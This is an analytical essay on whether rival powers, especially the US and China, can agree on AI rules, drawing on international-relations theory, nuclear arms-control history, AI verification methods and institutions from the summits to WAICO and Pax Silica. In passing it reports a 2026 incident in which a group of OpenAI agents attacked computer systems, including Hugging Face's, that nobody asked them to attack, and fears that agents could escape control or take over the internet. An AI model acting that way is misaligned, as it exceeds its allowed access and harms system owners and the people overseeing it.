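Another liberal tradition goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant thought republics would be slow to start wars because the citizens who paid for a war would have to consent to it. He proposed a federation of free states and feared that a single world monarchy would become a despotism. In the 1980s, Michael Doyle argued that established liberal democracies had almost never fought one another, although they had often fought other kinds of states. Supporters of this "democratic peace" theory point to voters who dislike the burdens of war, to habits of compromise, and to open debate, which makes a government's promises easier to believe.

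Liberals expect the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European democracies to find it easier to agree on AI rules with one another than with China. These countries could share test results, recognise each other's inspectors and coordinate the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei also proposes starting with democracies. He asks companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, after which democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

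A union of this kind might include most leading developers but leave out China. It would then be what Mearsheimer calls a bounded order rather than a world system.

An AI union could grow into a world system of governance if membership brought benefits that China wanted. GATT worked partly this way, since members could refuse their lower tariffs to countries that rejected the rules. An AI union might offer members chips, early warning of software flaws or access to markets. But Amodei also wants democracies to keep a lead over China "as large as possible", as NDTV quotes him. A union meant to hold China back would have little to offer it, and Chinese officials would have good reason to treat the union as an alliance.

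Realists doubt that democracy explains the peace among democracies. Christopher Layne studied four crises in which democracies came close to war and concluded that calculations of power settled them. In 1898, for example, France gave way at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, to Britain, which had a much stronger navy. Sebastian Rosato argues that American power may explain the peace among democracies since 1945 better than shared values do. The history of chip export controls gives his argument some support, because the Netherlands and Japan adopted theirs after American pressure. Even if the democratic peace is real, one of the two leading AI powers is not a democracy, so the theory explains cooperation within a bloc of democracies better than it explains an agreement between rivals.

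### Domestic pressure to slow down

Another liberal theory, which Andrew Moravcsik set out in the 1990s, holds that governments act for the domestic groups with the most influence over them, so conflict between states depends on what those groups want. In 2026, many employees of AI companies and several of the companies' chief executives asked for slower development. On this theory, that makes an agreement more likely than if the companies wanted only speed.

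On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. Their argument, as summarized in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, is that no company or country can slow things down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. He lists among the signatories Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI scientist who now works at Safe Superintelligence.

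AI companies face their own prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement among AI leaders that progress may need to slow, and that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. American companies have a way out that governments lack, because Congress could pass a law that binds all of them. Such a law would still leave the competition with China unresolved.

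Amodei's September essay went further than the letter and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, he cited an attack by a large group of OpenAI's agents on computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

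Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it kept its safety promises. He committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its rivals. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call to slow down, while Nikesh Arora, the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, questioned the motives behind it. His suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown could protect companies that are already ahead. But those companies would also give up revenue, and the employees who signed in July had less to gain from such protection than their employers did.

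Washington had already shown that it could slow a developer down. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials were concerned about similar capabilities. These cases weaken the argument that the United States could never make its companies obey a treaty. They don't show that it wants a treaty, because a government that cares only about national security would also keep dangerous tools from its rivals.

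President Trump rejected calls for more guardrails two days after Amodei's essay appeared. He said that the government already had enough power over the companies and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable. A president who believes this puts a very high value on victory, and cooperation in the repeated game breaks down when a player values victory that highly.

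Beijing objected to a different part of the plan. Amodei wanted the slowdown to preserve the American lead, and he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. To Beijing, a slowdown combined with a chip ban would look like a proposal that China stay in second place. Chinese officials called for cooperation over confrontation and rejected attempts to restrict their country's technology. Asianet Newsable attributes this response to the Foreign Ministry, while Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes criticism of the essay to the commerce ministry.

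Realists can fairly say that both replies support their view. Influential people in the American AI industry asked for restraint, and the president answered by pointing to China. Even the essay that called for global coordination treated China as a rival to keep behind. Liberals can use Moravcsik's theory to answer that other groups, such as investors and officials who want growth, had more influence over the White House. But they would need a change in policy to show that domestic pressure can overcome the rivalry, and these first responses contained none.

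The July letter asked for less than Amodei did, which makes it easier to accept. Governments could pay for research into ways of verifying a slowdown, and American and Chinese scientists could begin separately. This research would not slow AI development in either country or reduce the American lead. If the two governments still refused to support it, mistrust would be a poor explanation, because the research would be one of the few ways to reduce that mistrust.

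## Inspection, and what the nuclear record shows

If the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping to a limit on AI training, neither would have to rely on the other's word. But governments have rarely let rivals inspect the weapons they care about most. The history of nuclear weapons is the best evidence on when they do, and on what kinds of agreement two hostile great powers can reach.

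### Why states refuse inspectors

Arms races waste money, since two equal rivals could each cut their forces by a tenth without either gaining on the other. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) found this explanation incomplete because a state can prove that it isn't arming by admitting foreign inspectors, so they asked why states so often refuse.

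They argue that an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what they learned than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two states keep arming.

The first requirement can be written as an inequality. Let p be the chance that a period of secret work produces the new weapons, d the chance that the other side detects the work if it doesn't, and c the cost of the work. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapons than under punishment without them. S is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, and the cheater loses it on discovery. With δ as the discount factor, compliance is possible if

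δ[p + d(1 − p)]S ≥ δpG − c

The left side is what a cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

In an invented example, δ is 0.9, S is 10, G is 50 and c is 1. Inspectors need at least a 32 per cent chance of detecting secret work if that work has a 10 per cent chance of success, and at least an 86 per cent chance if it has a 20 per cent chance of success. If any inspection with more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would expose too many other military secrets, the two states can reach an agreement in the slower case, where the chance of success is 10 per cent, but not in the faster one.

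Coe and Vaynman also found that if inspection exposed no other secrets, an agreement would always be possible, however large the prize for cheating. With perfect detection, a state that broke the agreement would only start the arms race that would have happened anyway, and its rival would respond as fast as it would have without a treaty. This is encouraging for AI, where the prize might be very large, but it assumes that the agreement has not slowed the honest side's response. A country that had sold its chips and moved its engineers to other work would need time to catch up.

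Iraq shows how the fear of exposure can defeat inspection. The country had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding something. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had good reason to fear the inspectors even with no weapons to find, though he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

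Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, so France insisted on inspection. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have found that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

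The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the most useful precedent for AI, because careful design reduced what inspectors could learn. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections of its own sites. American officials later devised a sensor, placed at the gate of a missile factory, that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals' secrecy protected incompetence more than military strength.

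### When civilian and military uses look alike

Some technologies are easier to inspect than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classified 24 weapon technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and the economy use them. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses look alike, but if the technology is widely used, a close look also reveals a great deal about the rest of a country's military and economy.

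| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreement possible with spying or restricted inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear fuel: agreement possible with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: the "dead zone" |

In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspection but cannot safely allow it. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They did the classifying themselves and already knew the history, so the fit may look better than it would in a test on new cases.

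A technology's place in the table can change. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in 1972 through the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think changes in the rockets themselves mattered more. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from similar pads. By about 1970, the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets did not, so a photograph was enough to tell them apart.

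By contrast, American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspection could expose sensitive information.

Nuclear fuel is easier to inspect than its danger or secrecy would suggest. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspection would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack.

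### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to put nuclear technology under international control came before either superpower could destroy the other. In March 1946, the US State Department published a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential scientist. The two groups doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants owned by rival governments, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Individual countries would do only safe work, such as research with small reactors.

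This would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Inspectors would not have had to work out what a national enrichment plant was for, because any such plant would have broken the rules. The authority would also have spread its plants among many countries. If a government had seized the ones on its soil, other governments would have known at once and would have had plants on their own soil.

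President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He kept the international authority but added punishment for violators, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

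Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all they had within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspection while the United States still had the bomb, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up the bomb before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Both sides faced a commitment problem, because neither could be sure the other would complete its part of the bargain once the balance of power had shifted.

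On 30 December 1946, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. Talks continued without result, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

Rivalry alone might have defeated the plan. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb project in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. A survey of Soviet uranium and industry would have given American planners a list of targets while only the United States had atomic bombs, so the plan failed Coe and Vaynman's security requirement. Most members of the commission were friendly to Washington, and Moscow could expect any authority they set up to be friendly to Washington too.

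The terms made matters worse. Acheson later wrote that the words about certain punishment added nothing to a treaty and were almost sure to make the Soviets refuse. If a great power seized atomic plants, the others would have to accept it or go to war, whatever the voting rules. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946 while asking other countries to renounce them. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* goes further and claims that the plan's drafters "quietly intended" it to fail so that both countries could continue their atomic projects. That is hard to believe of Oppenheimer and Lilienthal, whose report was an earnest attempt at a workable plan, though some officials were content to keep the American monopoly.

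Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the period from 1944 to 1951. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, they describe the years just after the war as a rare moment when influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on a new weapon. They attribute the loss of support for this idea to Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. On this account, rivalry was one of several causes, and Washington controlled some of the others.

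The United States could have tested Stalin more fairly with better terms, by offering to stop making bombs on the day inspectors entered both countries while keeping the few it had until the system was working, but it never did. If Stalin had refused that offer, rivalry would be the obvious explanation. He probably would have refused, given his own bomb project and his fear of foreign inspectors, but the failure of Baruch's version doesn't prove it.

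An American proposal on AI could fail in the same way. If Washington asked China to open its data centres to inspectors while the United States kept its lead and its chip controls, Chinese officials would see another plan in which the country that is behind takes the first risk. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

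### A treaty to keep others out

Twenty years later, the same two rivals did agree on nuclear rules for most of the world. In August 1967, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam and the Soviet Union was arming it, the two governments submitted identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. All other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

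*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), an earlier article by Coe and Vaynman, interprets the treaty as an arrangement between the superpowers to stop other countries from getting the bomb, since both would lose influence if more countries had it. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb above all, and the United States did not want its allies to be able to start a nuclear war on their own. It was much harder for a smaller country to play the superpowers against each other once the two were working together.

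The NPT avoided the problems that had defeated the Baruch Plan. It did not require inspectors in American or Soviet weapons plants, so neither superpower had to reveal its secrets. It also did not change the balance between them, so fear that the other side would gain more was not an obstacle.

This reading leaves out some of what smaller states achieved. Vaynman and Volpe cite other scholars who found that several countries won concessions in return for joining. West Germany helped shape the inspection rules. The superpowers wrote the bargain, but they needed other governments to sign it, and a government that felt cheated could refuse.

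In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies and the difficulty of making a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 before testing a weapon. China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, denounced the treaty as a plot by the superpowers and did not join until 1992.

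Rivalry between great powers does not rule out a nearly worldwide system of rules with inspection, as long as inspection falls mainly on other countries. Washington and Beijing could make a similar bargain on AI, for example by agreeing to keep models that can help design biological weapons away from terrorists and small states. But such a bargain would be weakest against the greatest danger, systems that might escape control, because the two powers' own laboratories build most of them and a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would exempt those laboratories. China would also have to stop its companies from publishing their strongest models, and the companies would lose many of the users they have won abroad.

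### The end of New START

Treaties that limited the superpowers' own weapons have been less durable. New START, signed in 2010, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. In 2021, the Biden administration and Russia extended it for five years without conditions, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic and never resumed.

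New START did not allow a second extension, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to respect its limits for another year, but the two governments made no binding agreement before the deadline. For the first time in decades, no treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. The INF Treaty, with its factory sensor, had already ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile and withdrew.

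A sceptic could take this as proof that inspection was never the main problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington tends to tolerate violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The institute also doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their political aims. If it is right, Coe and Vaynman's model has a gap, because the model assumes that states will respond when they detect cheating. Inspectors could find a secret AI training run, but this would do no good if neither government wanted to end a trade truce over it.

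Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* likewise puts political willingness before the technical problem of sharing information safely. But willingness can change quickly. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can open the way to arms control. The INF Treaty came two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Nobody can predict such an opening, so it makes sense to design inspections in advance.

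Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces for nine years despite their distrust, and the inspections continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The treaty is a limited guide to AI, though, because its inspectors had missiles to count, and a single hidden missile would have changed little, whereas a single hidden AI project could matter far more.

### What inspectors could see of AI

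Large AI projects leave physical traces. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips needs more than 100 megawatts of electricity and large cooling systems that satellites can photograph. Inspectors could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with factory records and check the electricity bills. Because only a few factories make the best chips, an agency that tracked them from the factory would know roughly where the world's largest clusters were. Chips that smugglers had already moved, or that China made for itself, would be harder to trace.

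Inspectors can use these traces to set an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done. For example, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 216 gigawatt-hours, and an engineer who knows the chips can work out the maximum number of calculations that this energy could have powered. But inspectors cannot tell from electricity use whether the chips trained a new model or answered customers' questions, or whether those customers were civilian or military.

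Software leaves far fewer traces. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive that an engineer could carry in a pocket. Developers can adapt a civilian model for military work with much less computing than they needed to train it. They can also divide training between sites. A newspaper report cited in RAND's collection describes Chinese companies flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to avoid American chip controls.

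In RAND's collection, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would not work for general-purpose models. They argue that inspectors would need a model's algorithms, training data and details of how its owner used it to check what it was for, and that giving inspectors this information would expose military and commercial secrets.

Other researchers are more hopeful because they would inspect hardware instead. Baker (2023), whose study of nuclear verification Hatz reviews, argued that the difficulties could shrink to a level nuclear inspectors have handled if treaties focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods early. A cap on the size of training runs would apply to civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. The Acheson–Lilienthal report took the same approach when it proposed putting every dangerous plant under one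 authority.

Such a rule also restricts useful civilian activity. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers of the 1920s could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody was willing to give up lorries for arms control. A cap on AI training would be easiest to verify if it were low and covered everyone, but such a cap would also stop work on medicines and scientific research. A high cap that affected only a handful of projects would disrupt much less of this work, but it would need revision whenever new methods made smaller projects more capable.

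Two studies from 2025 examined what governments could check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues at Oxford assumed that states would try to cheat, and judged that governments could verify some agreements with existing technology, while others would need a few years of research and then time to install equipment. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check large-scale development and use, including security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. Most of the technology did not exist yet or had not faced a determined attacker.

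Governments could therefore start now with satellite photographs, chip counts, visits to declared sites and protection for employees who report violations. These methods would probably reveal a very large secret cluster, but they would show much less about what a declared cluster was doing. For that, inspectors would need an equivalent of the INF sensor, perhaps a device that confirmed the size of a training run without copying the model. Each government would need years of joint testing to be confident that the other had not tampered with the device or used it to spy.

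Training a model may also take only a few months, whereas a battleship took years to build, which gave naval powers plenty of time to react. If inspectors visited a site twice a year, a violator could train a model between visits. Continuous monitoring would solve this but would reveal more about how the site's owner worked.

A neutral agency would help if each government trusted it to report violations and nothing else. The IAEA has this role for nuclear material. But the CIA penetrated the inspections in Iraq, so Chinese and American officials would both have reason to ask who employed the inspectors sent to their countries.

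### An "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI itself. An "AI cartel", a coalition of leading states and companies, would set standards for putting AI into weapons. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips, use separate networks or explain their decisions in a form that people can check. The cartel would audit its members and deny military AI to countries that did not adopt its standards.

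The idea builds on the history of long-range rockets, which became easier to limit after the superpowers put their missiles in silos. They did that to protect the missiles, but Vaynman and Volpe think states could deliberately set weapons apart in this way. Leading powers would benefit because a rival that can see a weapon is more likely to fear it, and because visible weapons leave open the option of limiting them later.

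Companies would join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and could buy only from members. American chemical companies backed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which brought inspectors into their plants, partly because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. AI companies might also accept inspections to protect their sales, especially if a cartel put smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

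The cartel would struggle to detect a member that cheated. A watermark can prove that a system is military, but a missing watermark doesn't prove that it is civilian. To find an unmarked weapon, auditors would have to search the military networks that states are least willing to open. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the plan works only if the incentive to cheat is small. They assume that nobody can keep a secret lead for long, that the first state to reach AGI will not gain an overwhelming advantage, and that compliance will not reveal valuable corporate secrets. The people most worried about an AI race reject the second assumption because they expect AI to be decisive.

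The proposal also addresses only part of the danger. A clear line between civilian and military AI would reduce suspicion about weapons, but it would do nothing about a civilian system that its developer could not control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not military systems, and a watermark would not have made their attack less likely.

The cartel resembles the NPT in that a few powers would write the rules and use access to their technology to make others follow them. It would be a world system only if it included China. A cartel of the United States and its allies would work the same way, but China would have strong reason to build its own.

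### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works list large differences between the two technologies. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software spreads more easily than uranium. Chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and a trained model that anyone can copy has no exact nuclear equivalent. After Hiroshima, governments agreed on what an atomic bomb could do, while experts still disagree about the risks of advanced AI.

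Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because the comparison can also show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. For example, Ord notes that Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's main secrets despite extraordinary security, and concludes that a leading AI project could not count on secrecy to give it much time for safety research.

The timing of the nuclear agreements may be a better guide to AI governance than how the agreements worked. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. On that view, governments will reject limits if they still hope to win, and inspection if they fear being left behind. A lag of a few months between American and Chinese models might bring the two countries closer to the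 conditions of 1968 than to those of 1946. But in 1968 Washington and Moscow knew what the weapons could do and roughly how many the other side had, while Washington and Beijing don't have comparable knowledge of the AI systems of the next few years.

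## How rivalry has shaped AI institutions since 2023

Governments have set up AI institutions without waiting for better knowledge. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite an inventory of more than a hundred bodies that govern AI in some way. None of them can send an inspector into an American or Chinese laboratory if that country's government objects.

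Rivalry is one of several explanations for this weakness. AI companies lobby against rules, some governments reject any foreign authority, and poor countries may want access to AI more than limits on it. If a government changes its policy while the rivalry stays the same, the rivalry alone cannot explain the change.

### Bounded orders and the regime complex

John Mearsheimer's *Bound to Fail* (2019) gives a realist account of what great powers build instead of a world system. He calls a set of institutions an international order if it includes all the great powers, and a bounded order if its members belong to one great power's camp or region. An order is thick if its institutions strongly affect what members do in both economic and military affairs, and thin if they have little effect.

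During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each led a thick bounded order, with its own alliance and economic institutions. Both also belonged to a thin international order, which included the United Nations and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mearsheimer expected the United States and China to repeat this pattern, each leading a thick order while sharing a thin one for purposes such as arms control and trade.

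Other scholars describe AI governance as a regime complex, meaning overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with no hierarchy among them. One drawback is that a government that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another. But several bodies can also try different solutions, while a single world agency might choose the wrong rule for everyone. For example, if one group of countries required companies to report AI accidents within three days and another allowed a month, a third group could see which rule worked and copy it.

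Membership and the strength of rules are better tests of the two accounts than the number of institutions, since both accounts predict many. If Mearsheimer is right, allies should mostly follow the great power they are allied with, and the strongest rules should be within the two camps. In a regime complex, countries would belong to institutions in both camps and would sometimes oppose their own ally.

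### The AI summits

The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain invited China over the objections of some British politicians, and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration with the European Union. They recognised that the most capable systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to keep meeting, but nobody promised to change how they build AI. Even so, China and the United States had endorsed the same description of the danger, a year after Washington cut off China's supply of the best AI chips.

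At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement agreeing to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the summit but did not sign. However, the Chinese company Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, joined its American competitors among the 16 companies that promised to publish safety plans and to stop developing a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

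In November 2024, the United States, eight other countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes so that government laboratories could compare their methods of testing models. China was not a member, so the network came closer to a bounded order than the summits did, though its members only shared research.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Business opposition explains the American refusal better than rivalry with China does. Vice President J. D. Vance warned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes, but much of his speech was a complaint about "excessive regulation", especially European rules that burdened American companies. He also presented light regulation as a way for America to stay ahead, so the two motives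 are hard to separate. The British government said it refused because the text was too vague about global governance and included too little on national security.

The United States and China both signed again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where 88 countries and international organisations backed India's declaration. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could still sign because the declaration was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

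The subject of the AI summits changed as more countries joined. The 28 countries at Bletchley discussed catastrophic risk. The much larger group in New Delhi included many governments that had no advanced AI laboratories to restrain and had more reason to ask for computing power, training and investment. Rich and poor countries disagree about what AI governance is for, and their disagreement would have pushed the summits toward this change even if the United States and China had been allies.

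### The UN panel and the American refusal

In 2024, the United States and China supported each other's AI proposals at the United Nations. In March, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July, it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries develop AI skills. Both resolutions were non-binding and passed without a vote.

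In August 2025, the Assembly created two bodies, again without a vote. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish an annual report on the opportunities and risks of AI. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for governments, companies and other groups, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both are restricted to civilian AI. The panel may describe evidence but may not tell governments what to do.

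Washington objected even to this. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

The American delegation argued that AI governance was not the UN's business and that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. The second argument is about rivalry, but the first fits the administration's wider conduct better. In January 2026, President Trump had ordered American withdrawal from 66 international organisations, many of which worked on subjects such as climate and population, where competition with China mattered little. He repeated his objection at a summit in Shenzhen in November, saying that America opposed "any form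 of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government with this view of sovereignty would probably have refused a strong UN agency even if China had no AI industry.

The vote fits poorly with Mearsheimer's account, because close American allies approved the panel. But the panel only writes reports, so approving it threatened no country's security. China could safely support it for the same reason. Beijing has given up nothing by defending a UN role in AI while the UN has no power over Chinese laboratories, so its support does not show that it would accept inspectors.

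### China's proposed organisation

Premier Li Qiang announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race. The organization would be based in Shanghai and admit any sovereign state.

To see what was new about it, Guey and colleagues, three of whom work at Tsinghua University's industrial engineering department in Beijing, compared 15 AI institutions and agreements. They scored how strongly each emphasised certain principles, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each principle, and then calculated

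orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

One analysis scored the EU's AI Act at −2, the UN panel and dialogue at 0, and WAICO at +2. It also rated openness to new members, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state. Western bodies tended to have negative scores and restricted membership. The analysis concluded that no existing organisation besides WAICO combined an agenda centred on development with membership open to every state without a test of political values. The only other case with that combination was China's own 2023 statement of principles on AI governance.

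The result depends partly on how the index was built. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a body that strongly emphasised all five would score +1. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is open to all countries, scored +1. WAICO's part of the chart looks otherwise empty partly because the paper treats UNESCO as near the centre. WAICO's score is also based on an announcement, while several of its competitors were scored from negotiated legal texts, which usually contain more compromises. The paper's narrower point still holds, since UNESCO ties its AI work to human rights in a way that China's proposal does not.

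As of June 2026, WAICO had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but its founders had not settled who would pay for it or how members would make decisions. It scored one out of five for organisational machinery, tying with China's 2023 initiative and a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies for the lowest mark in the comparison.

Guey and colleagues see the proposal as "competitive regime creation", in which a dissatisfied state builds a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones. This fits the timing and the choice of Shanghai. But rivalry does not explain why other countries would join. Many have few chips and few trained engineers, and the Western bodies offer more advice about safety than help with getting chips or training engineers. China can gain influence by providing that help, which these countries would need even without the rivalry.

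If only China's partners joined, WAICO would be a bounded order, even if membership were open to others. It also seems very unlikely to decide against Beijing on anything important if China provides most of the money and staff.

### Pax Silica

The American counterpart is more openly selective. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026, and India signed in February, during its summit in New Delhi. The Netherlands, the home of ASML, attended the first meeting without signing.

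Rivalry explains Pax Silica better than it explains any of the summits. Members want to depend less on suppliers who might cut them off, and they had recently seen from China's restrictions on rare earths how much that could hurt. Companies that sell chips, minerals and data centres stand to gain from the investment, so business opposition was not an obstacle. Washington's dislike of global governance was not an obstacle either, because the coalition gives no foreign body authority over the United States.

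So far, Pax Silica is thinner than the orders Mearsheimer described. Its declaration is not binding, and it addresses who supplies the equipment for AI but sets no rules on how developers must test a model. If members later agreed to block the same exports or refused to buy Chinese systems, the coalition would become an economic bloc.

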